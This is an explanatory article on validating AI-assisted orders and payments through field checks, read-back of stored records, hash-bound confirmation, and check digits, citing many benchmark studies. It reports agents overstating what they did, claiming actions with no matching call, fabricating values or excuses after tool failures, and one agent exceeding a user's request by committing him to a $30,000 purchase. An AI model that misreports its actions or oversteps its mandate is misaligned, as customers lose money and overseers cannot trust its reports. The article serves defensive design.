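# Checking AI-driven transactions by system read-back and hash-bound confirmation

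## Which wrong values the control is meant to stop

System read-back with hash-bound confirmation is a method of checking orders, payments and record changes that a large language model helps to carry out. A large language model generates text by predicting what comes next, so it can produce a price, product code or address that no database contains. The method leaves the model unchanged and puts ordinary software around it. That software checks each field of the proposed transaction, shows the customer the values from the business's own records, ties the customer's approval to a hash (a digital fingerprint) of those exact values, and afterwards checks what the transaction did. The method is mainly meant to catch mistakes by the model. Fraud and deliberate attacks need other defences as well.

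### How a model places an order

A model by itself only writes text. To act on a shop or a bank, it needs tools, which are functions that a developer makes available to it. The developer gives the model each tool's name, purpose, arguments and argument types. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a small block of structured text with the tool's name and a value for each argument. A surrounding program reads the block, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes either another call or a reply to the customer. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for this exchange. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, describes it as the main interface through which agents in finance read market data and execute trades.

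The model generates every argument in such a call as text. Even if a product code appears a few lines earlier, the model generates it again, and nothing in the mechanism forces the copy to match.

A customer asks an assistant to reorder two widgets. The shop's database lists the widget at 25.00 USD with three in stock, and with 4.00 tax the order comes to 54.00. The assistant tells the customer 45.00. The database is the system of record, meaning the service whose entry is treated as correct for a price, a stock level, an account or a person. The 45.00 is a hallucinated value, meaning a value that the model supplies without getting it from the user or any system of record.

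Suppose the shop's server now stores the complete order as a staged transaction, which it does not yet carry out. Before the customer confirms, a read-back shows or speaks the staged values, fetched from the system of record: two widgets at 25.00 each, 4.00 tax, 54.00 in all. A state hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from the staged transaction and the versions of the records behind it. If one digit changes, so does the fingerprint. A matching hash can therefore prove that the order is still the one the customer accepted, but not that the amount was right. If the server had staged 45.00 by mistake, the hash would still match.

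### Where the wrong value comes from

Different errors can produce the same wrong total of 45.00, and each calls for a somewhat different check. The figure could be 54.00 with the digits swapped. It could also be the total for two widgets at a misremembered price of 20.50 each plus the tax, or at 25.00 each with a 10% discount that nobody offered and no tax.

Misreading the request is the hardest for software to see. Say the customer bought three widgets last time, and the model takes "reorder" to mean three again. The product exists, the stock covers it, and the total of 81.00 adds up at the same tax rate. Only the customer knows that the number should have been two. In simulated shopping with Claude-4-Sonnet as the agent, *ShopSimulator* (2026) traced nearly 80% of the errors at the purchase step to buying without confirming the details or after the shopper had explicitly refused. (GPT-5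 did the sorting of errors, so the figure carries that model's judgement.)

Customers rarely quote product codes, so a model can fill the gap from memory with a plausible code such as WIDGET-02 when the catalogue has W-117. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a similar error in a factory analytics system. A user asked about quality problems at the bonding station, and the model, Qwen3-32B, queried a station called BOND-1. The real identifier was S4, so the query returned nothing, and the agent reported that bonding quality was excellent, although the station had the highest rate of defect reports on the line that week. In the same way, a search for WIDGET-02 could return nothing and lead the model to report that the product is out of stock.

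*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, cites a 2024 benchmark in which models tended to make up plausible values for missing parameters when they should have asked. Models can also fill in optional fields this way. *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains* (2025) has a separate category for extra parameters that the user never mentioned. Express delivery on the widget order would be an example.

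A model can miscopy a value even when no information is missing. It may write W-171 when its input contains W-117, or copy a real code from the wrong place. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese customer-service benchmark, records a case of the second error with gemma-4-E2B-it, a small open model. While handling returns for two orders at once, the model put a gaming mouse's item number into the return for the keyboard order. The server returned an item-not-found error because the mouse was not part of that order. Writing W-171 for W-117 would not cause such an error if the shop also sells a W-171.

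The model may also have every input right and get the sum wrong. For example, it may add two items at 25.00 each and 4.00 tax and get 45.00 instead of 54.00. Whether anything stops this depends on how strict the tool is. The refund tool in the test environment of *trajectory-judge* (2026) accepts any positive amount up to the order total, provided the order exists and has not already been refunded. It does not check whether the customer is entitled to a refund. Many real tools may be no stricter, and they would accept a refund of 45.00 on a 54.00 order. The customer would then have to object. In the simulated shop of *StoreBench* (2026), the agents running it refunded less than the full amount, for whatever reason. The customers rejected the partial refunds, the returns passed their deadlines, and the shop paid fines.

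The last place a wrong value can enter is the assistant's report to the user. The assistant may write "Done, I've ordered your two widgets" when no order exists, or give the price as 45.00 when the order went through at 54.00.

A value can also become wrong without any error in the text, because the underlying data changes after the model reads it. For example, three widgets might be in stock when the model checks, but only one when it places the order. In *StoreBench*, the two weakest agents sent bulk refunds and restocking orders based on data that had since changed.

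### How often it happens

The cleanest recent count comes from *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026). It tested 18 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on 750 single requests each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool calls. Between 3.2% and 9.5% of the responses contained a plausible but wrong argument value. Larger models did only slightly better. Rates were 4.1% to 6.0% for the four models with 70 billion parameters and 4.8% to 7.2% for those with 8 billion. In the most accurate model, watt-tool-70B, wrong values made up nearly half of the errors.

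These requests were short and tidy, with well-defined tools, so the models probably did better than they would on messier ones. The category also includes values that the model misread, not only those it hallucinated. Still, if an order takes four calls and each has an independent 5% chance of a wrong value, close to one order in five will contain at least one wrong value.

*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) also found that larger models handled empty parameters and wrong parameter names better than smaller ones, but were hardly better with wrong values. Parameter errors mostly reduced task success by more than 12%, while choosing the wrong tool reduced it by less than 8%. Agents often detected a wrong tool and picked another, but after a wrong parameter they tended to accept whatever the tool returned.

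Ordinary code can catch many other mistakes from the call alone. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts errors by where software can detect them. A schema, the formal description of a tool's fields and their types, is enough to expose an invented tool name, a missing field or text in place of a numeric amount. An amount of 45.00 satisfies the schema even if it is the wrong amount. Newer proprietary models now rarely make the mistakes that a schema exposes. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 averaged zero calls in the wrong format, and even on the hardest puzzles they left out a required parameter about once per puzzle at worst. The benchmark gives no rate for values that are well-formed but wrong.

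The best figures on bad parameter values from proprietary models cover an older generation, so current rates may be lower. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, tested 57 models on 1,024 tasks patterned on real user logs. They reported parameter errors as shares of each model's errors, not of its calls. For GPT-5, invented parameters accounted for 10.75% of errors and wrong values for 6.53%; for Claude-4-Sonnet, the shares were 8.09% and 14.83%. The percentages are consistent with one error label per failed task. If that is how errors were counted, bad parameter values caused about 9% of all GPT-5's tasks to fail and about 10% of Claude-4-Sonnet's. The test also included tasks where the model should have asked the user a question. The best of the leading models got 52% of these right and GPT-5 got 32%, and the usual mistake was to call a tool instead.

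The test closest to the widget order is in *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026). Eight open-weight agents of 20 to 35 billion parameters each served simulated customers in 160 trials, using a catalogue of 10,000 products. Code checked the agents' statements about prices, stock and cart totals against the catalogue and the reconstructed cart, and 1.1% to 4.5% of the statements were wrong. Of the agents' claims to have taken an action, 5.0% to 15.8% had no matching tool call. The final cart held exactly what the customer wanted in 30% to 57% of the general shopping trials. Prices and stock never changed during a trial, so no value could become stale.

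Chethan reports a far higher rate. Across 72 tool calls in six industrial settings, Qwen3-32B invented 43% of the identifiers. This is a small sample from one model, and the tools accepted any string. When the software limited the field to existing identifiers, the rate fell to zero, so the 43% reflects the tool design as much as the model.

All such scores warrant some caution because the answer keys contain wrong values too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a travel task in which the customer cancelled two reservations and asked what the other flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, the sum of $402 and $306. The benchmark marked this as a failure because its key had $1,628, which included the cancelled trips.

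### Real transactions

No established source seems to have documented a real payment or order that went wrong because a model made up a number. The nearest case is in CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, which cites the New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman, a start-up founder, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It got him one for $30,000, which he could not afford. The price was real, but the agent had overstepped his request. The obvious place to stop would have been a read-back of the price before the agent committed him.

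The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety. Few people let agents buy things unaided yet, and a customer who hears 45.00 and pays 54.00 complains to the shop and gets the nine dollars back, without anyone publishing a report.

Companies differ on who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that Target's terms treat its shopping assistant's purchases as "transactions authorized by you", though the usual returns policy still applies. In KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, several banks similarly warned that a charge may stand if the customer authorised the assistant and it misunderstood. American Express told CBS News that it would protect eligible cardholders from charges that result from agent error. Evidence is also a problem, because when an agent buys on a merchant's website, the only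 record of the terms displayed at that moment is the agent's own (*Get In, Decide, Prove*, 2026).

### The chain of checks

Yeats and colleagues tried to catch the error inside the model by training simple classifiers on its internal activations to flag bad calls. The classifiers worked fairly well as research, but with the 70-billion-parameter models, a setting that caught 90% of the bad calls also flagged about a third of the good ones. A shop could hardly hold up that many correct orders. Comparing 45.00 with the stored 54.00 raises no false alarms of that kind, so long as the stored figure is right.

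Another option is to design the system so that the model doesn't have to copy the values. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (Chua, Huang and Wang, 2026), from Singapore Management University and Mastercard, describes a design that keeps card and user details in stored variables. The payment functions fetch the details from there, so the model never retypes them. This prevents miscopying in those fields but doesn't correct a misread quantity.

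The full chain runs in this order:

1. Field validation. Code checks the type, format and range of each field, then compares the values with other data such as the catalogue and the sum. This targets malformed fields, invented product codes and totals that do not add up.
2. Read-back. The server stages the order and shows its values from the system of record. This targets figures that the model misstated, such as the 45.00.
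3. Signed state hash. The server fingerprints the staged order and signs the fingerprint. This targets any change to the order, or to the price and stock behind it, between the read-back and the execution.
4. User confirmation. The customer accepts or rejects that exact order. This targets misread requests, and miscopied codes that lead to a real but wrong product.
5. Single execution and a check of the result. This targets duplicate orders and reports of things that never happened.

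Some errors get through all five. The system validates a transaction before asking the customer to confirm it because the customer can also approve a wrong one. *LedgerAgent* (2026) gives an example from a retail benchmark. A customer wanted the $989.70 refund for a returned tablet paid to his Mastercard, the agent proposed that, and the customer said yes. But he had bought the tablet with a gift card, and the shop's policy did not allow a refund to a different card. A check against the stored order details rejected the call.

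The term read-back comes from radio and telephone work. A pilot repeats an air traffic controller's clearance, and the controller listens for mistakes. Hospital staff who take a test result by telephone write it down and read it back to the caller. In both settings, the receiver repeats what they heard and the person who gave the message checks it. In this method, the system reads back the order it holds, whereas a literal transfer of the practice would have the model repeat its own version, including the price of 45.00. The customer can still check the quantity against their request for two. But they learn the price of 54.00 from the read-back, so they can only notice, if they do, that it differs from what the assistant told them, and decide whether to pay it.

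## Validating money, stock and personal-data fields

Field validation comes first because code can reject an impossible date or a total that doesn't add up before anyone has to read or approve anything. Schema validation checks that each field has the required type, format and range. Semantic checks then compare the well-formed values with other data, such as the catalogue, the order lines or a bank's account records.

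Suppose the assistant submits the widget order in JSON, the text format that most tool calls use, with the total in cents:

```
{"code": "W-117", "quantity": 2, "currency": "USD", "total": 4500}
```

The shop's schema requires a text code, a whole-number quantity of at least 1, a three-letter currency code and a whole-number total between 1 and 50000. This order meets every requirement. It fails only when a program multiplies the catalogue price by two, adds the tax and gets 5400, which doesn't match the order's total.

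### What a schema can force

Many providers can apply a schema while the model is writing, a technique called constrained decoding. A model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text a few characters long, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The decoding software rules out the tokens that would break the schema and picks from the rest. At the start of a total, for example, it rules out letters and quotation marks, so the model has to write a number. But if the correct total is 5400 and the model gives 4500 a higher probability, the constraint doesn't prevent the error, because both numbers fit the schema.

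Tests show the same split. In *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), the technique raised the share of output that met the schema from between 78.6% and 92.9% to 100% in all five small models tested. It fixed a price written as the text "4.98" where the schema required the number 4.98, but it could not supply a call that the model had left out. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid tool calls every time, and enforcing the schema changed their accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard by 0.0 points. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) includes a case similar to the widget order, in which the model's call to a tax calculator satisfied the schema but the benchmark rejected it because an argument value was wrong.

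*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) scored 21 models separately on schema compliance and value accuracy. Each model received a text, a question and a schema to fill in. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4 met the schema 99.97% of the time but got 82.5% of the values right and completed 48.6% of the records without a mistake. The best model for values, GLM-4.7, reached 83.0%. The top score fell to 67.2% on text extracted from document images and to 23.7% on meeting transcripts. In one meeting record, one model gave a product's target age as "25 to 35" when the transcript had 15 to 35.

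These scores probably understate how well a model would copy a price from a short tool result. Scoring required an exact match, so "United States" counted as wrong where the answer key had "American", and the models ran with reasoning turned off wherever the provider allowed it. The firm behind the benchmark also ranked its own model, which came fifth on text. When Singh and colleagues had the provider enforce the schema for three models on the meeting transcripts, value accuracy changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points.

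Enforcing a schema can even make wrong values more common. In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) had 22 older open-weight models turn 995 emails, such as sick notes and equipment requests, into JSON. With the schema only in the prompt, 1,597 outputs failed completely and the rest contained 14,171 mistakes, mainly wrong values. Also enforcing the schema cut complete failures to 18 but raised mistakes to 20,652. Part of the increase may arise because failed outputs have no values to get wrong, but flawless outputs also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. GPT-4o, tested for reference, made at least one error on 473 emails without enforcement and on 555 with it.

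*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, describes the danger of constrained decoding as turning visible format failures into valid but wrong decisions. The first check, for format, stops a malformed order but lets a well-formed wrong one through, so a shop that adopts constrained decoding needs its semantic checks more than before.

A schema can also limit a field to a fixed list. In Chethan's factory system, this change cut invented identifiers to zero. But *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that a list of ten tool names prevents the model from choosing no tool. Similarly, if a customer asks for something the shop doesn't sell, a list of product codes forces the model to pick a product the shop does sell, unless the list has an extra entry such as NOT_FOUND.

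The server should validate the finished output again, because constrained decoding does not always enforce the whole schema. *DConstrain* (2026) found 124 schemas for which XGrammar, a common constrained-decoding engine, accepted text that broke the schema. The audit covered only schemas that had already caused trouble, so this count doesn't indicate the overall failure rate. In other cases, the schema lacks the rule. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) cites a Google Calendar field whose written description sets a maximum of 250 entries, while the schema sets none. A shop that states its order limit only in the tool's description is relying on the model to obey it.

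### Money

Software should store money as a whole number of the currency's smallest unit, because computers hold most decimal fractions only approximately. In many programming languages, 0.10 + 0.20 gives 0.30000000000000004. UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, part of a standard for checkouts between shops and shopping platforms, uses whole numbers in its sample order. The currency is USD, two widgets cost 2500 each, the subtotal is 5000, the tax is 400 and the total is 5400.

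An amount can't be interpreted without its currency. The ISO 4217 standard gives each currency a three-letter code and a number of decimal places: two for the US dollar (USD), none for the Japanese yen (JPY) and three for the Kuwaiti dinar (KWD). An amount stored as 5400 of the currency's smallest units can therefore mean 54.00 dollars, 5,400 yen or 5.400 dinars. Code that always multiplies by 100 to get the stored value would turn 5,400 yen into 540,000 yen, and 5.400 dinars into 540 units, or 0.540 dinars. The code has to look up the number of decimal places for each currency instead.

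Limits also need to account for each currency's decimal places, since a cap of 50000 minor units allows 500.00 dollars but only 50.000 dinars. A cap catches errors of scale, such as 5,400.00 dollars for a 54.00 order, but not swapped digits, such as 45.00 dollars for the same order.

Under UCP, the merchant determines which currency applies and the buyer's location is only a hint, so the model doesn't need to choose the currency. A format check would accept Canadian dollars in place of US dollars, because CAD is a valid currency code.

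Only recomputing the total exposes the 45.00, and whether it does depends on where the inputs come from. If the model swapped two digits in the total, recomputing is enough to catch the error, because 2 × 2500 + 400 = 5400, not 4500. But if the model submitted the wrong price of 20.50 with the order, the check would miss the error, because 2 × 2050 + 400 = 4500. It would also miss the error if the model applied a nonexistent 10% discount and left out the tax, because 2 × 2500 − 500 = 4500. The code must therefore take the price from the catalogue, and the discount and tax from the shop's own rules.

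Once the server has calculated its own, more reliable total, it no longer needs the model's. Comparing the two is still useful, because a mismatch suggests that the assistant has also told the customer the wrong price.

A validator that rounds differently from the shop's billing system will reject correct orders over a one-cent difference. For two items at 1.30 each with 8% tax, rounding the tax on each item gives 0.10 twice, or 0.20, while rounding once on the whole order gives 0.21.

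Recomputation can't catch an error in its inputs. If the catalogue wrongly lists the widget at 20.50, two widgets with 8% tax come to 44.28, and that total adds up. If the model orders three widgets when the customer wanted two, the total of 81.00 also adds up.

### Stock

For a product, the software looks up the product code in the catalogue, checks that the quantity is a whole number of at least 1, and compares the quantity with the stock. Without the lower limit, a quantity of −2 could produce a negative total, which the payment code might treat as a refund.

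Comparing the order with the stock isn't enough when several customers order at once. Say the shop has three widgets and two customers each ask for two. Both requests read a stock of three and both pass, so the shop sells four widgets. A reservation prevents this by combining the check and the deduction in a single database operation: reduce the available stock by two, but only if at least two remain. The first request leaves one widget and the second fails. The reservation also needs an expiry time, or abandoned orders would tie up stock indefinitely. A checkout under UCP lasts six hours by default, which is a long time to hold two of the last three widgets. (A reservation doesn't fix the price, which the shop must check again when it carries out the order.)

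A catalogue lookup would reject the invented code WIDGET-02, but it would accept W-171 in place of W-117 if W-171 is also a product, such as a widget cover at 18.00. An order for two covers would then pass every check despite being for the wrong product, because the cover exists, the shop has two, and the total of 38.88 with 8% tax is correct.

The shop can narrow this gap when it has other data to check the order against. If the customer asked to reorder, code can check whether they have ever bought W-171. If they haven't, the server can send the order back for the customer to clarify. A first purchase has no such history, so the customer has to spot the mistake.

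### Personal data and check digits

Names, addresses and account numbers are harder to check because there is often no complete list of valid values. A format check requires a date to have a year, month and day, and a calendar check then rejects 30 February. A correctly formatted email address can still belong to a stranger. To confirm that the address works and that the customer controls it, the shop has to send a message there and wait for a reply.

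Addresses can be checked against postal data. The sample billing address in UCP's documentation, presumably by accident, pairs California with the ZIP code 12345, which belongs to Schenectady, New York. A format check would accept the address because the ZIP code has five digits, but a postal lookup would reject it. Neither check would detect that a customer's previous address had been used instead of the current one.

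The last digit of a payment card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the others. The Luhn check tests whether the digits are consistent. Code doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The sum must be a multiple of 10. In the widely used test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight digits add 8, and the total of 30 passes.

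For any first 15 digits, exactly one last digit passes the Luhn check, so a random 16-digit string passes one time in ten. The check is much better at catching copying mistakes. It detects any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, except between 09 and 90. If the 0 is in a doubled position, 09 adds 0 + 9 = 9 to the sum. After the swap, the 9 doubles to 18, whose digits add to 9, and the 0 adds nothing. The sum is the same, so the wrong number passes.

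International bank account numbers (IBANs) have a stronger test. Code moves the first four characters to the end, replaces each letter with a number from A = 10 to Z = 35, and divides the result by 97. The remainder must be 1. The textbook example GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32 becomes 3214282912345698765432161182, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97.

Because 97 remainders are possible, a random IBAN-like string passes about one time in 97. The test catches any single wrong digit and any swap of neighbouring digits. A swap changes the number by 9 times the difference between the two digits, times a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 97.

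A model that lacks a card number may well repeat one that appeared often in its training data rather than produce random digits. For example, 4111 1111 1111 1111 appears in much programming documentation, and it passes the Luhn check. Even a real number that passes both format and check-digit tests may belong to the wrong person.

A shop can add check digits to its own product codes. Under the Luhn rule, 117 gets the check digit 2, so the widget becomes W-1172. If the model swaps the middle digits and writes W-1712, the code fails because its Luhn sum is 13, which isn't a multiple of 10. The check catches any single wrong digit and any swap of adjacent digits except between 09 and 90. It catches the miscopied widget cover, which the catalogue lookup let through, but it doesn't help when the model copies the cover's complete code from the wrong line of a search result.

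### Checking the payee's name

For bank transfers, the payee's bank can supply what a check digit can't, which is a comparison with the name on the account. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) describes the European Union's version. The payer enters a name and an IBAN, and the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether they belong together. The reply is "match", "close match", "no match" or "verification not possible". After a close match, the payer sees the name registered for the account. After a no match, as EBA's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) explains, the payer gets a warning that the money may go to an account the named payee doesn't hold. (This EBA is the Euro Banking Association, an industry body, not the EU regulator with the same initials.)

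Euro-area payment providers have had to offer the check since 9 October 2025, and those in other EU countries have until July 2027. The European Payments Council (EPC), which runs the scheme, counted 2,768 participating providers in April 2026, all but 25 of them in the euro area (EPC, 2026). The Paypers' *Verification of Payee readiness by country* (2026) counted 2,806 providers on the register, of which 2,724 were answering checks on 24 October 2026.

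The United Kingdom introduced a similar service, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. *Confirmation of Payee reaches two billion checks* (2024) explains that the bank compares the name the customer entered with the name on the account and warns the customer if they differ. Pay.UK, which operates the service, reports in *Pay.UK publishes 2025 annual report* that more than 330 organisations use it and that they made over 2.7 million checks a day by the end of 2025. The UK regulator has directed some banks to join, and it fined Bank of Ireland UK £3.7 million for starting 14 months late, according to Credit Connect's *Bank of Ireland fined £3.7m after missing Confirmation of Payee safeguard deadline* (2026).

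Some evidence suggests that the checks prevent mistakes. In *Confirmation of Payee the journey so far*, Pay.UK reports a 53% fall in its measure of claims to recover payments. A survey in Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* found that 68% of people in Latvia had noticed the name check when making a transfer. Half of those said such services had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. These answers are self-reported, and some of the name mismatches may have been harmless spelling differences.

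Harmless mismatches seem to be common. *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*, from the Luxembourg bankers' association ABBL, reports that in the country's early figures 60% of checks gave a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, while 7% were not possible. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* cites a similar result from France, with full or partial matches in 80% of 180 million transactions. It's unlikely that one transfer in seven was going to the wrong person. A likelier cause is the lack of a common rule among banks, noted in EBA's *Verification of Payee*, for handling typing errors and companies that trade under several names.

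An assistant that blocked every "no match" would therefore stop many legitimate payments. The banks' checks don't block payments, but The Paypers warns that a customer who continues after a warning may lose the right to a refund if the money goes to the wrong account. Since the customer carries that risk, the software should show them the warning unchanged instead of letting the model summarise it. Businesses can turn the check off for bulk payment files, so payments in a file prepared by an assistant may get no name check.

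The bank's name check is most useful for catching a model's mistakes when the name and the IBAN come from different sources. If the customer names a supplier and the model attaches another firm's valid IBAN, the IBAN passes the mod-97 checksum, but the bank should report that the name doesn't match. If the model instead copies both the name and the IBAN from the wrong supplier's record, they will match. Retrying can also defeat the check. After a close match, the bank returns the registered name, and a model that resubmits with that name will get a full match without having confirmed anything. The name should come from the customer or the invoice, and code should prevent the model from replacing it with the one the bank returns.

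### Passing a reference instead of the value

The checks so far look for mistakes in values the model has written. A stronger design has the server fill in those values instead of the model. When the assistant searches the catalogue, the server labels the results, say, R1 to R5 and keeps a private table of the product behind each label. To order the widget, the model passes only R2 and the quantity. The server then looks up R2 in its table to get the product code, name and price. If the model writes R9, the server rejects the label because it never issued it.

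The same method works for saved cards, addresses and payees. The model passes "card 1", and code fetches the card number from the customer's account. The customer's identity should come from the login, so the model can't open another person's record by writing the wrong customer number.

Chua and colleagues' payment system applies this idea to information the customer must enter. When a task needs a card number, the program pauses and asks for it. Code checks the reply, including by running a Luhn check on the 16 digits, and stores the number in a state variable, a named place in the program's memory. If the check fails, the task stops and the system reports the failure. Card tasks and payment tasks have separate sets of variables and share only a few items, such as the user ID and card ID.

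The team tested the system with 1,000 requests, including 250 irrelevant ones that it should refuse. With GPT-4.1, it completed 99.6% of both card registrations and card lookups, and all the simulated payments. With Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, it completed 96.4% of registrations, 98.8% of lookups and 95.6% of payments. Llama 3.1-8B's highest rate was 10.4%, largely because it never started the right task. These rates measure the whole system, and the team didn't compare it with a version in which the models copied the card details themselves, so the results don't show how many errors the state variables prevented.

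Chua and colleagues' claim that critical information in this design can never be hallucinated holds only once the right value is in the variable. The customer can answer in ordinary language, and if a model extracts the card number from the sentence, the model can miscopy the number. The Luhn check would catch one wrong digit but not a swap of 09 and 90. A separate form field that sends the typed digits straight to the server would avoid the problem.

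References also leave the choice of product to the model. It can pass R3 when the customer meant R2, and the server will fetch an accurate record of the wrong product. A reference can't supply the quantity, because the quantity exists only in the customer's request. For both product and quantity, validation can establish only that the order is possible.

| Field | Check | Error caught | Error missed |
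|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Recompute from catalogue prices, discounts and tax | 45.00 for a 54.00 order | A correct total for the wrong quantity |
| Amount | Upper limit for each currency | 5,400.00 for a 54.00 order | 45.00 for a 54.00 order |
| Currency | Decimal places and the merchant's own setting | 5,400 yen sent as 540,000 | A wrong setting at the merchant |
| Product code | Catalogue lookup | WIDGET-02, which doesn't exist | W-171 for W-117, if both exist |
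| Quantity | Whole number of at least 1, with a stock reservation | Five widgets when the shop has three | Three widgets when the customer wanted two |
| Card number | Luhn check | Any single wrong digit | A swap of 09 and 90, or a published test number |
| IBAN | Remainder after division by 97 | Any single wrong digit or swap of neighbouring digits | Another person's valid IBAN |
| Payee | Bank's name check | The right name with a stranger's IBAN | A wrong payee whose name and IBAN match |
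| Address | Postal lookup | A Californian address with a New York ZIP code | The customer's previous address |
| Reference | Server's list of issued labels | R9, which the server never issued | R3 when the customer meant R2 |

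## Reading back the system's record instead of the model's words

An order can pass every field check and still be for the wrong thing, so the customer has to look at it before it goes through. The read-back shows them the stored order in wording that no model has written or edited.

### The procedure

After validation, the server saves the widget order in its database as a staged transaction and gives it a number, say 7731. Separate code then fetches order 7731 from the database, along with the catalogue entry for each product. This code shouldn't reuse the values still in memory from the model's tool call. If the model wrote 45.00 there, a display built from those values would also show 45.00, even if it was wrong. A fresh fetch also exposes any mistake the server made while saving the order.

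Next, the code puts the fetched values into a template, which is a fixed text with gaps:

```
Order {order_number}
{quantity} x {product_name} ({code}) at {unit_price}
Tax {tax}
Total {total} {currency}
```

For the widget order, the customer sees:

```
Order 7731
2 x Widget (W-117) at 25.00
Tax 4.00
Total 54.00 USD
```

The program shows the system's record in its own panel, outside the model's message. In a phone call, it would send the text straight to a speech synthesiser, which reads it aloud.

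The panel should take the product name from the catalogue. If the model wrote W-171 instead of W-117, the panel would show "Widget cover", and the customer would have a fair chance of noticing the mistake. If the panel used a name that the model supplied with the code, it could show "Widget" beside the code for a cover and hide the mistake. The customer still has to check the stored quantity against what they wanted.

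The program should also stop and report an error if a value, such as the tax, is missing from the record. Some templates print a blank or a zero instead, so ordinary software can show the customer an invented value such as "Tax 0.00".

### Why the model can't do the reading back

A model that has already written 45.00 will probably write it again if told to repeat the order before placing it. Having the model repeat the order is simpler than reading back the system's record, but it doesn't check either figure against the catalogue.

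Models are also poor at correcting themselves. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error, such as "1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning, the share of correct answers was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's reply. The paper calls this drop the "blind spot". At that rate, a model that corrected 80% of the errors in the user's message would correct about 28% of those in its own reply. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models were often able to find the error.

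A reasoning model may therefore be better at catching a bad sum. But *Self-Correction Bench* tested errors that a model could find by thinking, and a model can't correct a misremembered catalogue price that way. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having the model review its work in a separate session, where the work no longer looks like its own, but the reviewer would also need the catalogue price.

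A more tempting shortcut is to fetch the right values and let the model pass them on to the customer, but the model can make mistakes when copying them. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had 11 open-weight models copy lists of long decimal numbers into a program. The best, gpt-oss-120b, copied a list of 100 numbers perfectly every time, while several other large models never did. None of the 2,200 attempts at a list of 300 was complete. Each number had more than 20 digits, so the widget order is far easier to copy, and a good model would rarely get it wrong. A template avoids these copying errors because it inserts the values directly from the system's record.

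The fetch can also fail, and the model may then invent the missing value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance or a stock level, and made the tool return something unusable. With a prompt typical of deployed agents, 14.1% of the replies misled the user, either by giving an unsupported value or by declining to give one and inventing a reason.

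The rate of misleading replies depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported the failure. None were misleading when it returned an error status, but 45.3% were when it returned "ok" with the value blacked out. Requiring the model to write "OK" or "FAILED" on a separate line before answering cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. The model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is older and fairly small, and another Gemini model graded the replies, so the exact rates may not carry over to current systems. Systems that let a model report fetched values should still return an explicit error for every failed fetch.

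### Letting the model write with the record in its prompt

Despite these risks, a model that has the true state in its prompt does much better than one without it. The most direct evidence comes from *User-State Verification in Conversational Commerce* (Carvalho, Krivic and colleagues, 2026), which studied 90 real shopping sessions containing 2,000 events, from a fashion retailer and a reseller of luxury goods. All the authors work for Rezolve AI, which sells shopping assistants, and one also has a university post.

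The researchers rebuilt the state of each session by replaying its event log in order, starting with an empty cart. An addToCart event adds an item, a removal takes one out, and a purchase marks the order as complete. After each event, the rebuilt state shows the items in the cart and their quantities, whether checkout has started, and whether the order is complete.

They then defined four invariants, rules that a model's claims about the session must satisfy:

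1. If the model claims that the cart is empty or not empty, the replayed cart must agree.
2. Every item the model lists must be in the replayed cart, in at least the quantity claimed.
3. A claim about whether checkout has started must match the replay.
4. A claim about whether the order is complete must match the replay.

The quantity rule catches only overstated quantities, so a claim of two widgets passes when the cart holds three. None of the rules covers prices or totals, so an assistant could quote 45.00 for the 54.00 order without breaking any of them.

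The team tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3-0324, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-32B after each event. In the unconstrained mode, the model had to make claims about the session's state from a summary. The conservative mode also let it answer "unknown". In the trace-aware mode, the prompt included the replayed state. The table gives accuracy on the questions the model answered, with coverage (the share it answered) in brackets.

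| Model | Unconstrained | Conservative | Trace-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
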